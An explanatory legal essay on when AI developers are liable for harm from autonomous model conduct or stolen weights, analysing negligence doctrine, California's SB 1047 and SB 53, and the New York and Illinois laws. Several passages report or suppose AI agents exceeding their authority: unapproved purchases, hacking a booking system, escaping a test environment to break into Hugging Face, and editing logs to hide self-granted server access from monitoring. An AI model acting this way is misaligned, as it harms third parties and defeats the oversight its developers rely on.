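# Who is liable when an AI model acts on its own or is stolen: developer liability under AI safety law

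## How liability works when an AI model causes harm

AI developer liability law determines when the company that trained an AI model is legally responsible for harm the model causes. In the United States, most of it comes from tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them or damaged their property. Tort law is mainly state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed much of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. It therefore applies to a new technology even before a legislature passes a statute about it.

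Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have also written bills specifically about frontier models, the most capable general AI models. The bills usually define these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They repeatedly address cases where a model does serious harm that nobody asked it to do, and cases where someone steals a model and commits a crime with it. Tort law can deal with both, but with difficulty, because its rules developed around people who do careless or malicious things themselves.

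The developer is rarely the only possible defendant. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026), also lists the cloud provider, the business that customised and deployed the model, and the user who gave it a task. The safety bills concentrate on the developer, which decides how to train and test the model and how well to guard it.

### Model weights and agents

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), starts with the simple function y = 3x + 1, where a person chose the 3 and the 1. In a modern model, the numbers are set by training rather than chosen by a person. These numbers, called weights, are vast in number and arranged in a long series of matrices. When a user types a sentence, software converts it into numbers, multiplies them through the matrices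 and converts the result back into words. An engineer can read every weight and still not know what the model will do next, which matters when a court asks what the developer should have foreseen.

Weights are also data, so anyone who gains access to them can copy them. Ramakrishnan quotes a Vox report that OpenAI staff, with an armed escort, carried the weights of one of the company's models into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. Frontier developers mostly keep their weights private, on servers they control, and let customers use the model over the internet. This lets the developer watch for suspicious requests, cut off a user or correct a flaw it finds later.

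None of that works on a stolen copy. The thief runs it on other machines, where the developer cannot see requests or switch the model off. With modest technical skill, the thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Ramakrishnan makes these points about developers who publish their weights on purpose, but they also apply to theft because they depend only on who holds the file. Nobody can recall model weights the way a carmaker recalls cars with bad brakes. Recovering the thief's hard drive would not help much, since nobody could know how many other copies exist.

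*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) defines an AI agent as a model or system that can achieve complex goals with limited direct supervision or instruction. In practice, this means a model plus software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a command line, or a mouse and keyboard. Early mishaps were small. Haykel recounts how Operator, an OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his approval, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against such purchases. Axios describes an Australian user who asked his agent to get him a place in a full fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. In July 2026, an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Autonomous conduct" means actions like these, which no person requested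 or meaningfully supervised.

### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove five things.

The developer must first have owed a duty of care to the person harmed. A motorist owes one to pedestrians and other drivers, but a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning usually owes none. A developer's duty does not depend on a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company owes a duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, even if they have never used its product.

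The next element is breach, which means falling short of that duty, as a driver does by looking at a phone instead of the road. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, and that ignoring industry standards also weighs heavily. A safety law can therefore matter in a private lawsuit even if it doesn't let victims sue under it.

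The breach must also be the factual cause of the injury, meaning the injury would not have happened without it. Suppose a driver with broken brake lights runs into a cyclist in front of him. He was careless to drive with broken lights, but working ones would not have prevented the collision. Factual cause can be very hard to prove, and courts sometimes relax this requirement when the defendant was plainly careless. Ramakrishnan cites a 1962 case in which a ship's captain chose not to search for a crewman who had gone overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court of appeals made the defendant pay full damages even though no one could show that a search would have saved the crewman.

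Legal cause, also called proximate cause, limits which harms a defendant is liable for. The usual test is foreseeability. In an example from the textbook chapter *Negligence Torts*, a house painter spills paint on a parked car, and the car's owner has a heart attack as a result. The painter could reasonably have foreseen the damage to the car but not the heart attack, so he probably would not have to pay for the heart attack. A later act by somebody else, often a crime, can also break the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Such an act is called an intervening cause.

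Last, the claimant must have suffered a kind of damage the law recognises. If a careless van driver smashes a shop window, the shopkeeper can claim for the glass. If the police then close the street and the café next door loses a day's business, the café usually cannot claim, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss in negligence.

### Routes that do not depend on the defendant's carelessness

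Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm no matter how careful they were. It applies to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably be added to the list, but that courts rarely extend it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. That leaves the choice to legislators, and a New York bill addresses it.

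Under product liability, a person burned by a defective toaster can recover from the commercial seller without showing that the seller was careless. The plaintiff must show that the toaster was defective when it was sold and that the defect caused the burn. Lawyers often call this regime strict, although several of its tests are close to negligence in substance. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, though a federal trial court in Florida accepted in 2025 that a chatbot did, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The regime also covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so as Ramakrishnan shows, it does not apply to a model that the developer runs only inside its own company, or one that a thief copies from storage.

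An employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work. A courier company, for example, is liable if a courier knocks someone down on her rounds, but not if she does so on a private weekend trip. Some scholars would treat a developer as its model's employer. Ramakrishnan finds the analogy weak in several places. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds an unrelated stranger along the way, it has arguably stepped outside its "job". A model that has left the developer's control no longer acts on the developer's behalf, so the analogy fails for stolen weights. An employer is also liable only if the employee committed a tort, so a court would have to decide whether a model was "negligent" and by what standard. If nearly all competent doctors rely on the same diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs would not help the court.

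### Compensation, penalties, court orders and punishment

Suppose a factory leaks solvent into a river, and a farmer downstream sues for the value of his dead cattle. The money he wins for them is compensation. If the factory behaved outrageously, a jury may add punitive damages, which also go to the farmer. The environmental agency seeks a civil penalty, which goes to the state. A judge may also issue an injunction, which orders the factory to stop the discharge rather than pay money. A prosecutor may charge the plant manager with a crime. Conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including proof of a guilty state of mind, and can lead to prison.

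Most confusion about AI safety laws comes from mixing these up. A developer can face a penalty of millions of dollars under a statute that gives an injured family nothing. The family can sue under the statute only if it contains a private right of action, which lets injured people, and not only public authorities, go to court over a breach. Timing differs too. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish sanctions for breaking a safety rule, which a regulator can impose before anything has gone wrong, from damages, which are available only after someone gets hurt.

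Existing law already has an example of each, and "making AI companies liable" could mean any of the three. Axios reports that European regulators can fine companies under the EU's AI Act, and that a separate product liability directive will make it easier from December 2026 for people to claim compensation for harm from defective software. The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

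### Where the two events cause trouble

Many legal rules require intent, including those against battery, fraud and, in general, breaking into computers. When a model breaks into a network without being asked, no human intended the break-in, and the model cannot be sued or prosecuted because it is not a legal person. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, but he still wants courts to examine the developer's conduct rather than the model's.

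Some victims have no claim. For example, if a model tricks a stranger out of her savings while trying to keep its user's online business profitable, she can't sue for fraud because no human meant to deceive her. She can't recover for negligence either, even if the developer never tested the model for this, because her loss is purely economic. People who suffer physical injury do not face that obstacle. Ramakrishnan calls this gap in the law a remedial black hole and proposes that judges close it by widening the duty of care.

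A developer can defend itself by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI systems can take actions that are neither explicitly programmed nor entirely foreseeable to the people who develop or deploy them. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer predicted this, but the developer could arguably have foreseen the possibility. The outcome depends largely on how generally the court describes the event. Hardly any developer could have predicted that a particular model would attack a particular bank through a particular flaw, but it is much easier to predict that a capable agent might break into something while pursuing a goal, particularly after July 2026. Courts do not normally require a defendant to have foreseen the exact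 sequence of events, so the general description should prevail more often than not. However, van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts sometimes call an injury "unforeseeable" when they simply think it unfair to make the defendant pay.

Proving breach is also hard because the developer holds the relevant records. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside the system, because an event such as a self-driving car running a red light can be enough to infer fault. Ramakrishnan has proposed making this a general rule for AI models, so that a plaintiff who proves clearly flawed behaviour could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness. California already no longer lets defendants argue in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

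When a criminal uses stolen model weights to cause harm intentionally, that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. If the victim sues the developer instead, the developer will argue that the crime was an intervening cause. On the modern approach, as van der Merwe and colleagues describe it, misuse by a third party rules out liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers have publicly warned about misuse, so it is hard for them to argue that it was unforeseeable. States still differ, just as they have differed over suing gun manufacturers after mass shootings, and only some courts have held the keeper of a dangerous thing responsible for what a thief did with it. The victim must also prove factual cause. If the criminals could have done the same damage with a model that anyone can download, the theft made no difference, and a negligence claim against the developer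 fails however poor its security was.

### A test case

A hypothetical example helps compare the laws. An attack on a hospital's computer network kills 12 people, seriously injures nobody else, and causes $700 million of property damage. In version A, a developer's model carries out the attack on its own, without being asked. In version B, a criminal group steals the model's weights and uses them for the same attack. The $700 million excludes lost revenue, so the rule against claims for purely economic loss does not apply.

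The hospital attack, with its 12 deaths, is deliberately sized to count as a catastrophe under one California bill but not under a later California law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, set a threshold of $500 million in damage, both for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human. The attack exceeds that threshold. The later law, SB 53, concerns the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The attack is below both figures. An earlier Assembly analysis shows that a draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at 100 people, the number also used in bills from New York and Illinois. Ordinary negligence law has no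 such minimum, so the family of a single victim can sue.

What each regime would do for the people in this example depends on four questions. Who can sue, the families and the hospital or only a public official such as the state attorney general? What must the plaintiff prove, and does that include the developer's carelessness? What defence is open to a developer that points to the model's unpredictability in version A, or to the thieves in version B? And what remedy follows? In practice, the remedy is limited because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, a company cannot pay out more than it has. The largest developers could pay $700 million, but a judgment for that sum against a small start-up would leave most of the loss with the hospital.

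## California's SB 1047 and its duty to prevent critical harm

SB 1047 never became law. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed the final version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its text explicitly referred to both autonomous conduct and the theft of model weights, and legislators in other states later reused its central term, "critical harm".

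The bill applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, describes the cost threshold as a way to exclude small companies. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new one only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the 10^26 operations, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, so no existing model was large enough to be covered.

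### The definition of critical harm

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a critical harm was any of the following, if a covered model or a copy of one caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
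- A model acting with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs that is comparably severe.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths were enough.

The rule on unsupervised conduct covered only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A model may have none of these in the legal sense, so the court would have imagined a person doing what the model did and asked whether that person had committed a crime. The June draft told courts to assume that the imaginary person had the required state of mind. The final text left out that instruction, which would have let defence lawyers dispute whether courts should make the assumption.

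Three exclusions narrowed the definition of critical harm. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the model had been combined with other software and did not materially contribute to the harm. It also did not count unless the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had caused or materially enabled it. The word "storage" matters for stolen weights because a thief usually takes them from the developer's storage. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the August version, predicts that judges would ask whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway.

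An earlier draft more broadly excluded any harm that would not have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Assembly committee staff pointed out that this might excuse the maker of an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the maker could have stabbed people just as easily without the robot.

### Safety incidents as warning signs

The bill separately defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. The first was a model behaving autonomously in a way no user had requested. The second was the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them. The third was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the fourth was the unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable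 a critical harm.

A safety incident is an event that makes critical harm more likely, even if no harm has occurred. Suppose an employee copies a model's weights onto a private drive, and the company catches him before he can sell them. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no critical harm, but the developer would still have had to report the theft to the state Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The agent that bought eggs without its user's approval would not have triggered a report, because an unwanted grocery order does not raise the risk of critical harm.

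Having an incident was not itself a violation. Failing to report one was.

### What the developer had to do

Most of the duties began before training. The developer had to put in place reasonable cybersecurity protections, appropriate to the model's risks, against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. These protections had to cover "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled attackers with significant resources, such as a foreign intelligence service.

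The bill also required the developer to be able to shut the model down promptly and to have a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including risk from later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted copy. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance annually.

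Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The developer also had to take reasonable care to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond training and evaluation. These rules applied even to models used only inside the company, which product liability does not cover.

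Several of these duties would have made it easier for others to get evidence that developers hold. Developers would have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. The Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted protocol and audit report, and employees could have reported violations without fear of retaliation.

The bill's wording changed substantially over the spring and summer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March version.

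| Subject | Spring 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous conduct | $500 million of damage from conduct that would be criminal in a human | Mass casualties also count; the crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Security | Protections against unauthorised access and misuse, including theft and escape of weights | Reasonable protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification |
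| Shutdown | All copies and derivative models | Only copies the developer controls |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Restricted uses | Commercial, public or widespread use | Any release, and any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance |
| Basis of the penalty | Cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Cost of the computing power used for training |

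Amendments in June removed the explicit mention of theft from the security duty. This probably made little difference for outside hackers, who would need unauthorised access to copy the weights, and the duty still covered that. An employee with legitimate access who takes a copy fits the new wording less easily, although a court could have treated that as misuse.

Lawmakers narrowed the shutdown duty because of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot switch off downloaded copies, so the original duty would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. The June amendments limited the duty to modified and unmodified copies under the developer's control, but still applied it to "a covered model" without qualification. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) acknowledges that this wording could have confused people. The August text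 limited the duty to covered models and copies that the developer controlled, so it did not apply to stolen copies either.

Critics had claimed that the "reasonable assurance" standard forced developers to guarantee safety, although under the bill it did not mean full or practical certainty. According to Brookings, the switch to reasonable care probably made the law less demanding but more predictable, because courts have applied that standard for centuries. The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false safety statements and dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The final text gave some of the agency's work to a nine-member board.

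### Harm alone did not make a developer liable

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a developer only for violating the act, such as by skipping the required tests or leaving weights on a poorly protected server. A developer that had met its duties would not have been liable under the bill, even after a critical harm, and a developer could have violated the act without causing such a harm. Reporting on the bill often suggested instead that developers would be liable for any catastrophe their models caused. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) said that the Attorney General could hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, but did not mention that the developer must also have violated the act.

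Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, treats the bill's central duty as a step towards a negligence-based approach. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been decisive on its own. A developer whose protocol matched its competitors' would have had a credible defence, but Choi notes that in negligence law, following industry standards is not enough if the whole industry is too careless.

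The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk came closest to imposing liability without fault, because it did not mention the developer's knowledge or care. The Attorney General might have argued that even a careful developer violated the ban by releasing a model with a danger that its tests had missed. But the bill did not specify how to judge the risk, so a court could equally have judged it by what a reasonable developer would have known at the time.

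### What the Attorney General could seek

The best-known sanction was a civil penalty based on the market price of the computing power used to train the model. It was capped at 10 percent of that price for a first violation and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million floor, the caps were about $10 million and $30 million.

From January 2026, this penalty would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so injury to one person would have been enough. The money would have gone into a state law enforcement fund.

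The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, monetary damages, punitive damages and legal costs. In the spring version, the damages went to "persons aggrieved". The August version referred only to "monetary damages" and did not explain how victims would receive them, although the supporters' summary said they were meant to redress the harm. The bill also barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability under the act onto customers, and let courts disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid paying.

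The final text of SB 1047 would have allowed the training-cost penalty only after harm or an imminent threat, but it didn't put that condition on injunctions. The Attorney General could therefore arguably have asked a judge to make a developer fix its security before anyone stole its model. Brookings describes a broader limit, reporting that an amendment requested by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prevented the Attorney General from suing at all until critical harm had occurred or was imminent. In March, the Senate Judiciary Committee had described injunctions and damages as available only after harm or an imminent threat, and had listed the penalty without that restriction.

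The bill gave injured people no private right of action. It did not change their existing rights, so they could still have sued for negligence and used a violation of the act as evidence. Choi explains that breaking a statutory rule is sometimes enough to prove carelessness, a doctrine called negligence per se.

### The hospital attack under SB 1047

In version A of the test case, where the model acts unasked, the $700 million of damage is enough for a critical harm whether or not 12 deaths count as mass casualties. The rule on unsupervised conduct fits well, because a person who deliberately broke into a hospital network and damaged it would commit a crime. The cyberattack rule is less certain to apply, because it required an attack on critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure by how badly its loss would affect matters such as public health in the state, so the developer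 could argue that one hospital is too small to qualify.

The Attorney General would still have had to show a violation. If the developer's records showed that the model had broken into other systems during testing, and the developer released it without new safeguards, the Attorney General would have had a strong case. If thorough tests had revealed nothing of the kind, the developer would probably have won. Blaming the model would not have helped the developer much, because the bill treated unsupervised conduct as something to test for and guard against. Choi thinks that even under ordinary negligence law, a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is likely to remain responsible.

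In version B, the theft comes first, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report it, perhaps before the attack on the hospital. After the attack, the Attorney General would have asked whether the developer's security was reasonable. A break-in through a server the company had neglected to update would suggest a violation, but one by a foreign intelligence service that defeated strong protections probably would not.

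The developer would next argue that the thieves caused the deaths. The attack could still count as a critical harm, because the definition included harm that a model materially enabled. But the penalty clause required a violation that "causes" death or damage, and did not mention enabling. The Attorney General could have replied that poorly protecting a dangerous model was itself an imminent threat to public safety, which the clause also covered.

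The developer could also have relied on what was probably a drafting mistake. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The thieves might have spent a few thousand dollars retraining the model to stop refusing requests, in which case their copy would not have been a derivative. The June draft had no cost condition, and it is hard to see why legislators would have wanted to exclude cheap modifications. A court could have avoided the problem by treating the retrained copy as still the original covered model.

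In both versions, the training-cost penalty is small next to the loss. If the computing power had cost $200 million, the penalty for a first violation could have been at most $20 million. The hospital and the families would have had to rely on damages won by the Attorney General, or on their own negligence claims. In version B, the developer could also have argued against those claims that the harm was unforeseeable. Choi says courts have sometimes held hijackers to be foreseeable, but that the argument for unforeseeability is stronger when outsiders retrain a model and its behaviour changes substantially.

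### Objections and the veto

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the user who intended the harm should be liable, because a developer cannot foresee or block every possible use. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm "and many inconceivable ones". Supporters replied that leading companies had already promised the White House, in July 2023, to test their models before release and to protect unreleased weights. By August 2024 the bill required only reasonable care, which does not oblige developers to anticipate inconceivable harms. But Choi points out that this standard works less well when experts disagree about good practice. He suggests judging AI developers by the customs of their profession, as courts judge doctors, which would give them more leeway than SB 1047 did.

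The narrower shutdown duty only partly answered the objection about open-weight models. Developers would still have had to take reasonable care before publishing weights. Brookings notes that determined users could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found it careless to publish a dangerous model at all. Brookings says ordinary tort law may already lead to the same result.

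The original developer also remained responsible for modified versions until someone else's fine-tuning reached the threshold for a new covered model. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that this was feasible. They cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, showing that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour.

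Critics also objected to using size as a measure of danger. A coalition of industry associations argued in the spring that the threshold would soon be obsolete, and that it would burden responsible developers of large models while ignoring dangerous small models. Wiener replied that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used in training. He argued that passing 10^26 operations made it prudent to test a model, though it did not prove the model was dangerous. The final bill let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost floor.

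The governor agreed with the critics on this point. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as those the bill covered, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. This objection has some merit, since the protocol and audits were compulsory whatever the model was for. However, a model's size determined only whether its developer had duties, and the risk partly determined what those duties required.

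In his veto message, Newsom did not criticise the bill's penalties or its standard of reasonable care. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" to be clear and enforceable. The following year he signed a narrower successor, SB 53.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made the opposite criticism in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). He argued that developers should pay for the harm their frontier models cause even if nobody can prove a specific failure. He was writing about the spring version of the bill, but his main concern applies equally to the August version. Nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, so a developer can adopt every recognised precaution and still cause a disaster. The Attorney General would then struggle to show that the developer should have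 done something better, especially if nobody had thought of a better method at the time.

Weil also questioned basing penalties on training costs, because an expensive model is not necessarily a dangerous one. He proposed basing them on risk and requiring developers of potentially hazardous models to carry liability insurance, so victims could collect more than the company could pay.

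## The reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and every frontier developer to report certain serious incidents to the state. It contains no general duty of reasonable care. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. None of the three requires a developer to compensate anyone, but each can affect what an injured person is able to prove in an ordinary negligence suit.

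After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert working group, and SB 53 sought to put the group's June 2025 recommendations into law. Legislative staff described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By then, legislators had made concessions to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

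New York's legislature passed a first version of its law in 2025 and later replaced the whole text. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes most of its definitions from California's law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois penalties and audit date in the table come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

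| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Closely follows the other two |
| Large developers, with extra duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Closely follows the other two |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as California | Closely follows the other two |
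| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
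| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Can victims sue under the act? | No | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Under New York's law, a developer therefore cannot wait to report until an internal investigation has settled every doubt.

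The safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, must explain how a large developer tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the risks it finds. The plan must also cover models used only internally and how the developer protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. The California committee's staff pointed out that SB 53 sets no particular standard for any of this. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York requires a detailed description of how the developer "handles" each one, which leaves less room for generalities, but in both states the developer chooses its own precautions.

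Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not need a framework. New York's main penalty clause covers only large developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue could hide an incident without risking that penalty.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. New York uses the same wording.

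- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

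Deception is the only kind of incident that is reportable before anyone is harmed. Suppose a developer uses a model for routine programming, and the model edits its own activity logs to hide that it has given itself access to other servers. The developer would probably have to report this, because the model has disabled the monitoring that would reveal a more dangerous act. If the model had merely claimed to have run a software test that it skipped, few people would see a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer initially makes this judgment itself, so the state may never learn of a case that the developer decided not to report.

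None of these laws' definitions covers a silent theft of model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's most capable model and the developer discovered this the next morning, the developer would not have to report it. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. With early notice, officials could warn likely targets or look for the thieves before they use the model.

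The 24-hour rule does not close this gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has been hurt. Read literally, the rule can help prevent only injuries after the first.

The laws also don't require developers to report every expensive intrusion. For example, a model might escape its developer's control and destroy $300 million worth of a shipping company's data. Because nobody was injured and the damage is below $1 billion, the developer would have to report the event only if it also involved deception of the kind the laws describe. The same condition would apply to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

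Stolen weights can cause even greater losses without triggering a report, because the definition of catastrophic risk depends on how the harm comes about as well as its size. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades the control of its developer or user. If criminals used a stolen model to destroy $2 billion of business data, chose each target themselves and hurt nobody, the attack would arguably fall outside the definition, because the criminals would be supervising the model closely and it would be obeying them as its users. The attack would fall within the definition if they let the model choose its own targets.

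Some of these events may become known in other ways. California protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection. Large developers in California and New York must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that conceals a theft and then assures the public that its weights are secure could violate this rule, even though it had no duty to report the theft. Developers that operate in Europe have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

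### The hospital attack under the three laws

The attack in the test case is too small to be a catastrophe under these laws. But a single death is enough to make a loss of control or a weight theft reportable, so California and New York require a report in both versions. Illinois very probably does too.

In version A, the developer might argue that it never lost control of the model because it could have switched the model off at any time. It can make this argument because California and New York do not define loss of control. But the argument is not a strong one, since the power to switch off the model is little use if the developer learns of the attack only after patients have died.

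In version B, the developer may know about the theft for months before it has anything to report. Even after the attack, it may not know that the criminals used its model, since they ran it on their own machines. The reporting period starts only when investigators or the developer's own staff link the attack to the model.

None of these laws compensates the families or the hospital. If the developer followed its framework and reported on time, it owes the state nothing. If it broke its framework, the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, about 0.14 percent of the property damage. The cap in the SB 1047 example was $20 million. Victims therefore still depend on negligence law, and the new statutes help them mainly by creating evidence.

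### Breach of a statute as evidence of negligence

Victims could try to use a breach of these laws to prove negligence, under the doctrine of negligence per se, as they could have done with a breach of SB 1047. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), for example, New York's highest court held that driving a buggy after dark without the lights that a statute required was negligence in itself, unless the driver had an excuse.

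The three states give such a violation different weight. New York courts generally treat an unexcused violation of a state safety statute as negligence. Under California's Evidence Code, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. In Illinois, a violation is evidence of negligence, which the jury considers with the other evidence.

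The statute must also have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. In the classic example, the 1874 English case *Gorris v. Scott*, a shipowner failed to put sheep in the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost his claim because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading among animals.

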